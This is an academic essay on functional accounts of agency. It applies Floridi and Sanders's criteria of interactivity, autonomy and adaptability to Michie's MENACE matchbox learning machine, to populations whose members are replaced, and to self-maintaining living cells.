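# Functional accounts of agency: interaction, autonomy and adaptation in artificial systems and in populations whose members are replaced

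## The three criteria and the terms they need

On a functional account of agency, whether a system is an agent depends on what it does and how its parts work together, not on what it is made of or whether it has experiences. This lets us ask the same question about a person, a dog, a piece of software, a company and a colony of ants. The best-known version is in Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which sets three criteria: an agent responds to its environment, can change without a prompt from outside, and can change the rules by which it changes.

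The word "agent" has long had a sense wide enough for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, which draw on the Oxford English Dictionary, trace the earliest English use to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force able to act on matter. Twentieth-century philosophers of action used a narrower sense. Donald Davidson assumed that agency is essentially intentional action, and what philosophers now call the standard theory reduces the agent's role in an action to the role of mental states and events. On this theory, someone opens a window when her wish for fresh air and her belief about the window cause the movement in the right way. A thing with no wishes or beliefs performs no action of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the standard theory as an account of one central kind of agency, which leaves open whether there are others.

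Floridi and Sanders came to the subject from ethics, where an agent is the source of a moral action and a patient is whoever or whatever receives it. Floridi (2013) points out in *The Ethics of Information* that environmental ethics had greatly enlarged the class of patients, while the class of agents had hardly grown. Business ethics had admitted companies and governments as agents, but only as collections of human beings who remained the real source of whatever the organization did. Floridi thinks this leaves out good or harm that arises from many small local interactions and has no single source, as well as the work of software that runs independently of the people who built it.

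Floridi leaves mental states out of the conditions for agency because observers cannot be sure of knowing them. Making agency depend on intentions, he argues, would require privileged access to them, from inside the agent or from a God's-eye view, which nobody can guarantee in practice. He would rather judge agency by what anyone can observe. One could add goal-directed behaviour to the conditions, but this would not separate artificial systems from human beings, since artificial systems already show it, and it would make groups and institutions harder to analyse. For free will, Floridi wants only a practical test: the system could have acted differently had it chosen differently, and it could have chosen differently because it is interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive. He dismisses the wider debate about determinism. Responsibility needs a longer answer, which comes after the criteria.

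The argument from access is about evidence, so it gives a reason to leave intentions out of a usable test but does not establish that agency has nothing to do with them. This does not undermine Floridi's account, because he does not claim to define agency by necessary and sufficient conditions. He offers what he calls an effective characterisation, a way of telling agents from other things once one has chosen which features to look at.

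### States, rules and levels of abstraction

For the purposes of the criteria, a system has states and a rule for passing from one state to another. A British traffic light has four states (red, red with amber, green, amber) and a rule that takes it from each to the next. If *s* is the present state, *i* the input, if any, and *T* the transition rule, the next state is *T*(*s*, *i*). A rule may also allow several next states, often only because the description omits whatever determines which one follows. A transition is external if it takes in input or gives out output, and internal otherwise.

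What counts as a system's state depends on which features one records. Each feature is recorded as an observable, a variable with a fixed range of possible values. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A car's owner may record where it is kept at night, how many people have owned it and whether the alarm works. A mechanic records the condition of the engine and the bodywork, and an insurer records the running costs and the market value. All three have a correct model of the same car. A buyer who combines the owner's observables with the mechanic's works at a lower, more concrete level than either of them, because the buyer's set includes both of theirs. A higher level is more abstract and has fewer observables.

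The choice of level decides which changes look spontaneous, because "without a stimulus" always means without a stimulus among the observables. If only a car's speed is recorded, the car seems to accelerate by an internal transition. If the position of the accelerator pedal is recorded too, the same change is a response to input. Floridi gives the example of a thermostat whose colour is the only observable. When the colour changes, the thermostat has changed state without an observed input, so it is autonomous. If the description also includes, as inputs, the changes in the surroundings that cause the colour to change, the thermostat is interactive and no longer autonomous.

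Floridi denies that this lets an observer call anything an agent, because the observer picks a level for a purpose, and that purpose can be criticised. He follows Alan Turing, who avoided defining intelligence by first fixing a level, a typed conversation through a computer interface, and then specifying what a machine had to do to count as intelligent at that level. Two people who disagree about whether something is an agent may have different observables in mind, in which case their claims can conflict only once they agree on a level.

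### Interactivity, autonomy, adaptability

Floridi starts from a human being, Alice, because humans are agents if anything is, and looks for the level of abstraction at which she qualifies for the right reasons. At a very abstract level, an agent is any system in an environment that starts a change, has an effect or exerts power. Both Alice and an earthquake meet this definition. (Siponen (2005), in *A Pragmatic Evaluation of the Theory of Information Ethics*, quotes the comparison from a 2003 text that predates the published paper and calls the human being Henry.) Earthquakes are hardly agents, so this level leaves out too much detail, and Floridi restores some of it with three criteria.

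The 2004 paper's abstract briefly defines interactivity as response to a stimulus by a change of state. The full definition also requires that the agent can act on its environment. A seismograph that nobody reads meets the abstract's definition because it changes state when the ground shakes, but it doesn't meet the full one because it does nothing to its surroundings in return. The full definition is more useful for deciding cases.

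Autonomy is the ability to change state without a stimulus. In the notation above, there is some state *s* from which *T* leads to a different state even when the input is empty. A system with only one state cannot do this, so every agent has at least two. This definition requires less than the word usually implies. Moral philosophers tend to use "autonomy" for governing oneself by principles one accepts, and engineers often use it for a machine's running without supervision. A pendulum has no principles, but it is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense because it keeps swinging without a stimulus.

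Adaptability is the ability to change the transition rules themselves, replacing a rule *T* with another rule *T*′ so that the same state and input now lead to a different state. A chess player who loses a bishop changes state, but she changes a rule if she then gives up the opening that led to the loss. The full definition is again narrower than the abstract, which mentions only the ability to change the rules. Under the full definition, the agent's interactions can change them, which ties adaptation to experience and makes it a kind of learning. At a level that hid the schedule, a clock that switched to a new rule on a preset date might count as adaptable under the abstract's wording, but not under the full definition. Whether something changes a rule or only a state can itself depend on the level, as in the later example of a game-playing machine made of matchboxes.

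Three yes-or-no criteria give eight combinations. In his book, Floridi sets them out at the same level of abstraction, which is what an ordinary video camera would record in about thirty seconds.

| Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Floridi's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A rock |
| No | No | Yes | None |
| No | Yes | No | A pendulum |
| No | Yes | Yes | The solar system; a closed system |
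| Yes | No | No | A postbox; a mill |
| Yes | No | Yes | A thermostat |
| Yes | Yes | No | A juggernaut |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alice, a human being |

The rock counts as inert only at this level of description. A finer description would include the light it reflects, and a long enough recording would show it interacting with its surroundings through erosion. Floridi leaves the second row empty because, at this level, he finds it hard to conceive of something that adapts but neither interacts nor changes by itself. He does not argue for the other entries, though most are self-explanatory. The pendulum swings with nobody touching it. A postbox takes in letters and a mill takes in grain, and neither does anything new until more arrives. A juggernaut, a massive force that crushes what lies in its path, affects what it meets and keeps moving, but never alters the way it moves.

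Two entries in the table are less clear. The solar system is listed as adaptable but not interactive. This fits the abstract's short definition of adaptability, which leaves open what changes the rules, but is hard to reconcile with the full definition, in which interactions change them. The thermostat is also listed as adaptable, yet a few pages later Floridi describes a hospital thermostat that reads the room temperature and the patients' condition and controls the heater, and classes it as interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptive. Only a futuristic version, with autonomy and the power to regulate its own criteria of operation, would be an agent. The table is more useful for showing that the criteria can vary more or less independently than for classifying other systems.

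### Moral agency and responsibility

Many agents are not moral agents. Floridi calls an action morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and he defines a moral agent as an agent capable of such an action. He imagines a hospital in which an observer watches two agents, H and W, through a security camera. Each records the patient's condition, adjusts the room on its own initiative and revises its procedures based on earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is an artificial system, but the observer cannot tell which is which. Floridi concludes that anyone who counts the human as a moral agent at this level must count the artificial system as one too.

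Floridi and Sanders then treat morality as a threshold on the observables. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it, whatever the agent's motives. If the observables are numerical, one can write the threshold as a function that takes their values at a given moment and returns a single number. The agent is good as long as that number never exceeds an agreed tolerance. For a program that filters email, the number might be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly, and the tolerance might be 1%. People have to set the tolerance by ethical judgement, and for a company or a human being they may be unable to quantify everything that matters.

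Floridi calls an agent "accountable" if it is the source of a morally qualifiable action, and "responsible" only if one can properly praise or blame it, a judgment that takes its intentions and knowledge into account. (In ordinary English, "accountable" usually means answerable.) Something can therefore be a moral agent, in his sense, even if nobody could sensibly praise or blame it. Siponen quotes an example from the 2003 text in which a dog is the source of a morally good action without being a responsible agent.

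Engineers also remain responsible for what they design and how, even if their software is called a moral agent. Floridi compares them to parents, who may bear some responsibility for how their adult children behave but do not go to prison if a son in his thirties turns out to be a serial killer. Finding that a system meets the three criteria does not by itself show whether the system or its engineers are responsible for anything.

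### The definitions of the 1990s

Computer scientists had been arguing about the word "agent" for years before Floridi and Sanders wrote, because programmers had begun to call their products agents and colleagues wanted to know how an agent differed from any other program. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions. The widest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, was anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input is perceiving and producing output is acting, every program is an agent. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's definition, one of the more demanding, required a computer system, usually software, that is autonomous, senses, acts and communicates.

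Franklin and Graesser proposed their own definition, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later through what it does now. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output normally has no effect on its later input and because it stops running until someone calls it again. A spelling checker that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur might qualify. An ordinary thermostat does qualify, which they accepted as a strange result at the lower extreme of their definition.

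Franklin and Graesser treat learning as optional, listing it with mobility and the ability to communicate among the properties that define narrower classes of agent. Floridi and Sanders require adaptability but not an agenda, so simple regulators such as the plain hospital thermostat are agents for Franklin and Graesser but not for Floridi and Sanders. Franklin and Graesser also make agency relative to an environment, so a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in a room without light. For Floridi and Sanders, agency is relative to a level of abstraction, and whether the same robot in that room is an agent depends on what the observer records.

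A functional account can count both a whole and its members as agents. Franklin and Graesser give the example of Sumpy, a program that looked after a computer's files. Its four parts respectively wandered through the file system, compressed files, backed them up and put Sumpy to sleep when the machine was busy. Each part had its own access to sensing and acting and its own simple agenda, so each met their definition of an agent, as did Sumpy as a whole. Floridi likewise counts a company as an agent at a suitable level of abstraction, though its employees are agents too.

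### Wholes whose members change

Sumpy kept its four parts, but many wholes do not. Turnover is the replacement of a whole's members over time while the whole continues. A population-level process is a pattern of activity that belongs to many members together and can be described without naming any of them. A motorway traffic jam illustrates both. Cars join at the back and leave at the front, so within an hour the jam may contain none of its original cars. Meanwhile, the jam itself moves slowly backwards, against the direction of the traffic. An engineer can describe its length, density and speed without identifying any car.

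A traffic jam can outlast the cars in it, but that alone does not make it an agent. It changes state and affects the drivers who reach it, but nothing in this description suggests that its transition rule changes. An orchestra is a harder case. Suppose that over twenty years every player retires and is replaced, and that the orchestra now plays slow movements faster than it used to, whoever is conducting. The audience could not tell from the performances how this happened. Older players may have passed the rule to newer ones at rehearsal, or it may be recorded in pencil marks on the printed parts that the library gives each newcomer. Or perhaps no player ever changed her habits, and the management hired people who already played faster.

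The three criteria can be turned into questions to ask about any candidate for agency. The list here is based on Floridi and Sanders's criteria and adds two questions for populations. Floridi and Sanders don't give such a list themselves.

1. At what level does the description stand? The answer names the observables, since a verdict with no level attached to it cannot be checked.
2. Where is the boundary? Floridi and Sanders leave the observer to say what belongs to the system and what to its environment. Rival accounts, which come up with the living cell, require the system to mark itself off, to be the main source of what passes between it and its surroundings, and to have a standard of its own.
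3. What counts as a stimulus? This depends on the boundary. The arrival of a new violinist is an input to the orchestra if she comes from outside it, and an internal rearrangement if the orchestra includes its reserve list.
4. What changes unprompted? One looks for a change of state with no input among the observables, and then checks whether the level is hiding an input that it ought to include.
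5. Which rule changes? It takes two occasions to show this, with the same state and the same input but a different result, and some account of what made the difference.

For a population there is more to settle:

6. What carries the rule when members leave? It may be the remaining members, a written record, the physical surroundings or the way in which the whole recruits. If nothing carries it, the adaptation goes when the members go.
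7. Does the change belong to the whole or to its members? Members can each learn while the pattern among them stays as it was. The whole can also come to behave by a new rule although no member has learned anything, because members with different fixed habits have taken the place of the old ones.

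## A matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses

In 1961 Donald Michie published a report on a machine, built from matchboxes and coloured beads, that learned to play noughts and crosses. He named it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Machine Learning Explained* that Michie lectured in surgical science at the University of Edinburgh, which did little to help him get time on a computer. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* cites Michie's report. The machine is a good first test of the three criteria because anyone can open the boxes and see everything that changes.

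Each box stands for one position that the machine can face on its turn, and has that position drawn on the front. Inside are beads of several colours, one colour for each square where the machine could play. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) explains how an operator gets a move from a box. The operator finds the box that matches the board, shakes it and tilts it forwards, so that the beads run down to a V-shaped partition. The colour of the first bead to arrive determines the move. The human opponent replies, and the operator repeats the process with the box for each new position until the game ends. The operator leaves the used boxes open to show which moves to reward or punish.

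Sources differ on how many boxes there were, though nothing about agency depends on the difference. Michie gives 287, and Gardner (1991), in *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine*, gives a round three hundred. Brooks counts 304: one for the machine's opening move, 12 for its second, 108 for its third and 183 for its fourth. (The fifth move needs no box, since only one square is left.) 304 is probably the better number, because it comes with a breakdown that readers can check and Michie's figure does not. Both Michie and Brooks treat positions as the same if one is a rotation or reflection of the other. If these are counted separately, Brooks puts the total at 2,201.

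### What one game does to a box

Because of symmetry, there are only three different opening moves: a corner, the middle of an edge, and the centre. The opening box therefore starts with three colours of bead, four of each. Boxes for the second, third and fourth moves start with three, two and one beads of each colour respectively. After a win, the operator returns the bead that came out of each open box and adds three more of its colour. After a draw, the operator returns each bead and adds one more of its colour. After a loss, the operator keeps the beads out of the boxes.

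If a box holds *n* beads for a move and *N* beads altogether, the machine has a chance of *n*/*N* of playing that move. After a game in which it plays the move, the chance becomes (*n* + *r*)/(*N* + *r*), where *r* is 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The table shows these chances for the opening box and for a fourth-move box with one bead for each of three moves.

| Result | Opening box: beads for the move played | Its chance next time | Fourth-move box: beads for the move played | Its chance next time |
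|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 4 of 12 | 33.3% | 1 of 3 | 33.3% |
| Win | 7 of 15 | 46.7% | 4 of 6 | 66.7% |
| Draw | 5 of 13 | 38.5% | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Loss | 3 of 11 | 27.3% | 0 of 2 | 0% |

A single loss makes a corner opening somewhat less likely, but it rules out the fourth move the machine played in that game. Michie wanted this effect because he thought later moves probably contributed more to the result. The rule can also empty a box, and the machine then resigns if a game reaches the position that box represents, as Scroggs (2015) explains in *MENACE*.

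The first tournament lasted 220 games and 16 hours. According to Scroggs, the machine was drawing consistently after 20 games. Michie then tried more unusual moves, which worked for a while until the machine stopped losing to them too. Brooks suspects that Michie was coaching the machine with carefully chosen games, because neither Brooks nor others who simulated it saw it do so well so quickly.

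Brooks's simulation gives better evidence of what the bead rules can do by themselves. Its only change to the rules was never to remove the last bead. Before any training, the machine lost 76% of its games against a perfect player and drew the rest. Brooks then trained it for 4,000 games against an opponent that moved randomly a quarter of the time and perfectly otherwise. After that, it drew 99% of its games against the perfect player. Training for the same number of games against a wholly random opponent barely helped, and the machine still lost 72% of its games to the perfect player. The machine's later play therefore depends on which opponents it has played, as the full definition of adaptability requires.

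### A change of rule or a change of state

Suppose an observer records only the board positions, moves and results. Over several hundred games, the machine's responses to the same position change because of how earlier games went. At this level of abstraction, its transition rule has changed, so the machine is adaptable.

The observer has to look for a shift in how often the machine plays each opening. Two games with different openings prove nothing, since a box whose contents never change will also yield different colours. Telling a 33.3% chance from a 46.7% chance with the usual statistical confidence takes about a hundred openings, and the beads would have to stay the same throughout.

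An observer who can look inside the boxes can count the beads of each colour, so the bead counts become part of the state. Let *s* be the position on the board and *b* the contents of all the boxes. An observer who sees only the play sees the machine move by a rule *T*<sub>*b*</sub>, and later by another rule *T*<sub>*b*′</sub>, but not what caused the change. For the observer who also sees the beads, the state is the pair (*s*, *b*), and one rule takes each pair, together with the opponent's move or the result of the game, to the next pair. That rule includes the shaking of the box and the three extra beads for a win. Because it is the same after 4,000 games as before the first, MENACE does not adapt at this level, although its state changes a great deal.

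Brooks makes much the same observation in different terms. By his count the machine starts with 1,720 beads representing 1,087 adjustable numbers, and learning only raises and lowers those numbers. It adds no boxes and no new ways of sorting positions. What MENACE learns about completing a diagonal affects only the box where it learned it, because it has no representation of three in a row that it could apply to other positions. Michie's second paper under the title *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) defines machine learning as the modification or creation of stored information structures by a program. MENACE fits that definition whether the stored information belongs to the state or to the rule.

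The same problem arises with the rule for updating the chances of each move in a later version of the machine. Michie had a program written for a Pegasus 2 computer that simulated the essentials of the matchboxes, then modified it to judge each result against the average of past results. A draw now strengthened the moves that led to it if the program had mostly been losing, and weakened them if it had mostly been winning. Someone who could see the chances of all the moves, but not the running average, would find that the updating rule had changed. If the average is added to the observables, the rule is fixed again.

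Any system whose rules change in a lawful way can be redescribed in the same way. If we count whatever determines its present rule as part of its state, the system follows a single unchanging rule. This presumably applies to humans too. If Alice gives up a chess opening because something in her brain has changed, and brains change according to constant laws, then a sufficiently detailed description of her includes no change of rule. A critic who refuses to call MENACE adaptable because its update rule is fixed therefore needs some further reason for calling Alice adaptable.

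### The person who draws the beads

The machine easily meets the criterion of interactivity, because it responds to the opponent's move with one of its own, which changes the board that the opponent faces next. Autonomy is harder to establish, because the matchboxes do nothing when left alone.

Brooks splits the human work between two people to make their roles plain. Alan operates the boxes, and Donald plays against them. Alan looks up each position in a printed table, opens the box with the number he finds there, takes out a bead without looking and uses another printed list to convert its colour into a square. He needs no judgement and does not have to know that he is taking part in a game. Brooks concludes that the combination of Alan and the boxes learns, and that boundary seems right. Alan contributes movement, but he has no more influence over the choice of square than a motor would.

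But putting Alan inside the boundary does not make the system autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, which requires a change of state without a stimulus. Donald starts each game by handing over an empty board, makes a move before each of the machine's later moves, announces the result and decides whether to play again. At the level where his messages are inputs, the machine does nothing until one arrives. Because the machine draws its move at random, Donald's message does not determine which square it chooses, but the draw still happens only because he sent the message.

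There are two ways to find some autonomy in the machine. One is to describe it in finer steps. When Donald announces a loss, Alan goes along the row of open boxes and puts aside one bead after another, and after the first of these steps the rest follow with no new input. This is a slight case of the pendulum's kind of autonomy. The other way is to move the boundary again. Michie's Pegasus program played both noughts and crosses, at about a game a second, with no moves from outside. The whole running program changes state without a stimulus, but it is no longer interactive, because its opponent is part of it. If the boundary is drawn around the learning player alone, that player is interactive and has to wait for its opponent.

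In ordinary use, MENACE is therefore interactive and hardly autonomous, and an observer who watches only its play would call it adaptable. It is closer to the plain thermostat than to Alice. It would count as autonomous if we recorded its moves and ignored Donald's, but that description would omit a plainly visible input.

### Users, designers and the choice of level

Frances Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use the difference between the two levels to object to Floridi and Sanders. They compare a user's view of an artificial agent with its designer's, and they classify the tables that control such agents as unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. An agent with an unmodifiable table may impress its users, but its designer can see that it differs from a human. Grodzinsky and her colleagues conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent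 and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They argue that the designer would still have strong moral responsibility even if the agent had a fully modifiable table and was capable of a kind of learning and a kind of intentionality.

On a natural reading of the terms, MENACE's table is modifiable but not fully so. The bead counts change after every game, but the printed lists Alan uses to match a position to a box never change, and neither do the rewards of three beads and one. A fully modifiable version might revise its own rewards, or add a box for a distinction that the existing boxes didn't capture.

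The objection is persuasive as an argument about responsibility. Michie chose the starting beads, the rewards and the treatment of symmetrical positions, so it would be odd to excuse him for the machine's habits because he had not personally counted out the beads that produced them. Floridi and Sanders can accept most of this, since they too keep engineers responsible for what they design. The objection is weaker as an argument about agency, because it works only if the designer's level is the one that counts. Alice may also have a fixed rule when she is compared with the machine at an equally fine level, though no designer wrote it down and can be asked about it. That difference matters a good deal to whom we should blame, and less obviously to whether she or the machine adapts.

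In *Un-making Artificial Moral Agents* (2008), Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller argue that distinguishing levels of abstraction does not settle whether computers are moral agents, and that some levels are dangerous because they hide the people who are part of a computer system. They see the dispute as a struggle over what such systems will be taken to mean, and they deny that there is a true status to discover. They advise describing computers in ways that keep them connected to the people who build and use them. The play-only view of MENACE illustrates their worry. If Alan cheated by slipping extra beads into a box overnight, someone who saw only the moves would attribute the improvement to learning.

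The cheating example shows how Floridi's reply, that others can criticise the purpose behind a level, might work in practice. An opponent who wants to know whether yesterday's trick will work again can reasonably watch the play and ignore the beads. A referee investigating Alan cannot, because the play-only level leaves out what the referee needs to find. Anyone who insisted on that level to the referee could be corrected, and would have to explain why they had left out the beads. But the reply only works if someone is in a position to object. A company that describes its product at a level that omits its own staff has stated its choice openly, and may still get its way. Johnson and Miller's worry about power therefore still stands, even if it is not a reason to reject levels.

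Some critics object to making moral agency relative to a level of abstraction. In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Richard Lucas (2012) argues that there are no natural levels of abstraction, and that the level Floridi and Sanders use for moral agents is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality naturally. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, count this relativity among the theory's serious defects. They prefer the standard account, which requires mental states. That account rules out matchboxes as moral agents at every level, but it brings back Floridi's worry about access to mental states.

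### Does a frame make agency arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, have since argued in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency is relative to more than the choice of level. They start from a different list of conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and steers its behaviour in light of that goal. They argue that applying each condition first requires a choice that the system does not determine, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

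The case of Alan also involved a choice of boundary. Abel and colleagues take an example from Nan Jiang in which the boundary of a learning program can either include its random-number generator or leave it out. The same choice applies to the shaking of the matchbox. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables one includes. Attributing goals to a system requires a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, since one can credit even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° with the goal of setting the room to 20°.

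Their account of adaptation bears most directly on MENACE. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. If any change of output counts as adaptation, a policy is adaptive whenever it responds differently to different situations. If only a new response to the same situation counts, the same policy is not adaptive. For Floridi and Sanders, the verdict depends on the observables, but here two people can agree on every observable and still disagree about which changes of behaviour count. Because a thermostat meets only the looser standard, this may also explain why Floridi's table lists it as adaptable when his later discussion does not.

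Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later work. The argument shows that a verdict on agency needs a frame, but not that all frames are equally good, so they claim more than they have shown when they call the choices "arbitrary". They themselves suggest that one might select a frame by its predictive or explanatory power.

As a test, suppose Alan operates a second MENACE in the usual way, except that he always puts back exactly the bead he took out, so the machine cannot learn. An observer who wanted to call it adaptable could record its moves but not the board. Its second move would then seem to follow different rules in different games, depending on what the opponent had done. Recording the board as well removes this apparent change of rule. But recording the beads does the same to the adaptation of the real MENACE, so the mere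 fact that a fuller description removes the change of rule does not distinguish the two machines.

The two machines do differ once the board is cleared. The machine that cannot learn plays exactly as it did on its first day, however many games it has played, while the real one's earlier games affect how it plays the next. In Brooks's simulation, one copy of MENACE trained for 4,000 games against a perfect player and another for 4,000 against a random one, and both then played an opponent that errs a quarter of the time. The copy trained against the perfect player won 38% of its games and lost 14%, while the copy trained against the random player won 50% and lost 30%. An observer who watches the play will say that the copies follow different rules, and one who watches the beads will say that they are in different states. Either way, the copies play differently from the same empty board because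 of whom they played before.

The two descriptions also constrain each other. Anyone who knows the bead counts can calculate how often the machine will choose each move in a given position, and so predict what the observer of play will see. Levels are like frames of reference in physics in this way. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but neither is arbitrary, and anyone who knows the speed of the train can convert one into the other. With MENACE, the bead counts can't be recovered from the chances of each move, since many different bead counts give the same chances.

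We still have to choose how long a change must last before it is useful to call it a change of rule, because the matchboxes don't settle this. The position on the board also affects what the machine does next, but it lasts only until the end of the game. For an opponent who plans to play again tomorrow, it is sensible to count only changes that last from one game to the next, such as changes to the beads in the boxes.

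## The living cell, which replaces its own parts

With MENACE, an observer decided whether Alan belonged to the machine, and Michie decided that a win was worth three beads. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, deny that anything so dependent on outsiders is a genuine agent. They require an agent to define its own individuality, be the active source of its interactions with its environment, and regulate those interactions by its own norms. Abel and colleagues built their argument about reference frames on a version of these conditions. The main example in *Defining Agency* is a living cell, which also has turnover, since its molecules keep breaking down and the cell makes others to replace them.

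### Who draws the boundary

A desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer form a workplace only because someone calls them one. A clock's parts are physically joined, but what belongs to it as a clock still depends on what somebody uses it for. Barandiaran and colleagues take from the philosopher Hans Jonas the idea that an artefact's identity depends on the people who recognise it, whereas an organism's identity is its own.

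They then argue by regress that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, the observer, who is also an agent, would need a second observer, who would need a third, and so on without end.

The regress supports a weaker conclusion than this. It stops as soon as one kind of agent marks itself off, and living observers may be that kind. Floridi and Sanders could accept that Alice marks herself off and still let her draw the boundary around a thermostat or a company. Excluding the company requires the further premise that a boundary drawn by someone else is never enough for agency, which is the point in dispute.

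### Being the source of an action

An agent does things rather than merely undergoing them. Several theorists have tried to define this difference in terms of energy, proposing that an agent gathers energy and channels it into work. A cell meets this test when it pumps ions out through its membrane, but not when it bursts because water has flowed in. A gliding bird is a counterexample, since gliding towards a target is surely something the bird does, even though the wind supplies nearly all the energy and the bird steers with slight wing movements.

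Another approach is to test statistically whether changes inside a system reliably come before changes in its surroundings and help to predict them. If they do, the system looks like the source of those changes. But the usual measures assume that the statistical pattern is stable over time and that the relations are close to linear, which may not hold. They also work poorly for brief, decisive events. For example, if one person dives off a cliff into the sea and another falls, gravity and air resistance govern both descents in the same way, apart from a split second at the edge. The measures would probably not detect the difference without a large sample of nearly identical cases.

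Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation. Let *S* be the state of the agent and *E* the state of the environment:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>τ</sub>(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

*Q* stands for all the conditions on the interaction. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike, since each changes depending on both. The third introduces the asymmetry, because during some interval τ the agent's own state alters *p*, one part of those conditions. The diver's leg muscles turn an interaction with solid ground into a free fall. The same movements in the middle of a field would produce a hop, because the rest of *Q* would be different. The bird also qualifies, since it changes how the wind acts on it without having to overpower the wind.

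The asymmetry disappears if a modeller treats *p* as one more variable of the system, because the third equation then joins the other two. MENACE's change of rule disappeared in much the same way once the bead counts were part of its state. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, cannot be rewritten like this. But they admit that the choice between a parameter and a variable is often the modeller's, and they would like a more principled criterion. Until someone finds one, this condition depends on the description almost as much as Floridi and Sanders's criteria do.

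### Going well or badly

A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors are not her actions because they lack a norm, a standard by which they could succeed or fail. Unlike an animal looking for food, a planet following the law of gravity cannot fail. Barandiaran and colleagues require the standard to come from the system itself, so a score that an engineer assigns to a robot does not count.

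They check the three conditions against other cases. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth serves a norm of the kitten's own body, but the kitten is not an agent in that interaction because its mother is the source of it. A cell that gains from passive osmosis is not the source of that interaction either. The definition applies to a system *in a particular interaction*, so kittens and cells may still be agents in others, as the kitten may be when it crawls towards its mother.

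### How a cell makes itself

The account still has to explain how a system could have a boundary and norms that nobody gave it. The simplest illustration is a protocell, a stripped-down cell that researchers simulate or try to build. Its membrane encloses a network of chemical reactions.

1. Food molecules enter through the membrane, and the reactions turn them into the protocell's own components. Some of these are catalysts, which speed up other reactions in the network.
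2. Some of the reactions make the fatty molecules that form the membrane. New ones take the place of those that have broken down or drifted away.
3. The membrane keeps the catalysts and their ingredients close together. Without it they would disperse, and few of the reactions would continue.
4. The reactions therefore maintain the membrane, and the membrane makes the reactions possible. If either fails, the other runs down.

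A living cell has organisational closure, meaning that its parts produce and maintain one another. Recent work defines this more exactly as closure of constraints. A constraint, such as a catalyst or a membrane, channels a process without being consumed by it, whereas a food molecule is consumed. A set of constraints is closed when each depends on a process that another member of the set channels. The cell still needs a constant supply of matter and energy from outside, and would fall apart without it.

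According to *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a free-living cell must make all its large molecules from what it takes in from outside, maintain an internal environment in which they work, and assemble them into a whole that can keep maintaining and reproducing itself.

Because of closure, turnover in a cell also differs from turnover in a traffic jam or an orchestra. The jam replaces its cars but does not make any, and a violinist who leaves the orchestra can go on playing. A catalyst exists because the cell made it, and the reactions it speeds up would soon stop outside the cell. Metabolism is a population-level process, and the part of the network that is still working carries it from one set of molecules to the next. The cell, rather than its molecules, is thus a candidate for agency. El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025), in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems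 in Biology*, stress that biologists need to individuate living systems both at a moment and over time. Closure offers a criterion for both, since whatever takes part in the mutual production at a given moment belongs to the cell then, and the cell lasts as long as that production continues.

Because the cell would fall apart if it stopped repairing itself, some conditions are good for its continuation and others are bad. Whether this is enough to ground a norm is disputed. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, questions the claim that organisation can ground norms independently of an observer, while *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* defends closure as a scientifically respectable basis for purpose. The cell will perish unless it mends its membrane, but it follows that it *ought* to mend it only if its survival already counts as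 a goal. Defenders can reply that a cell, unlike a planet, still exists only because it has kept mending itself. That gives survival a special status in cells, but perhaps still does not show that they ought to mend themselves.

The theory of biological autonomy, associated with Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio among others, develops this view into a general account of organisms. The idea goes back to Kant, who described a living thing as cause and effect of itself. An organism's purpose is intrinsic, because the activity of its parts helps to explain why those parts still exist, whereas a machine's purpose is extrinsic, because it exists to serve somebody else's ends. In this theory, agency is the part of self-maintenance that controls exchanges with the environment, as when a white blood cell pursues a bacterium or a plant grows towards the light. Organisational closure is not enough for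 agency, since an ecosystem might be closed in this sense and still not be an agent.

Di Paolo has pointed out that a system that only produces itself could survive in stable surroundings but die as soon as they changed. Autonomy theorists therefore distinguish a minimal agent from an adaptive one, which can detect that conditions are getting worse and modify its own activity, sometimes by shifting to a different organisation. They disagree about whether only the adaptive kind counts as an agent.

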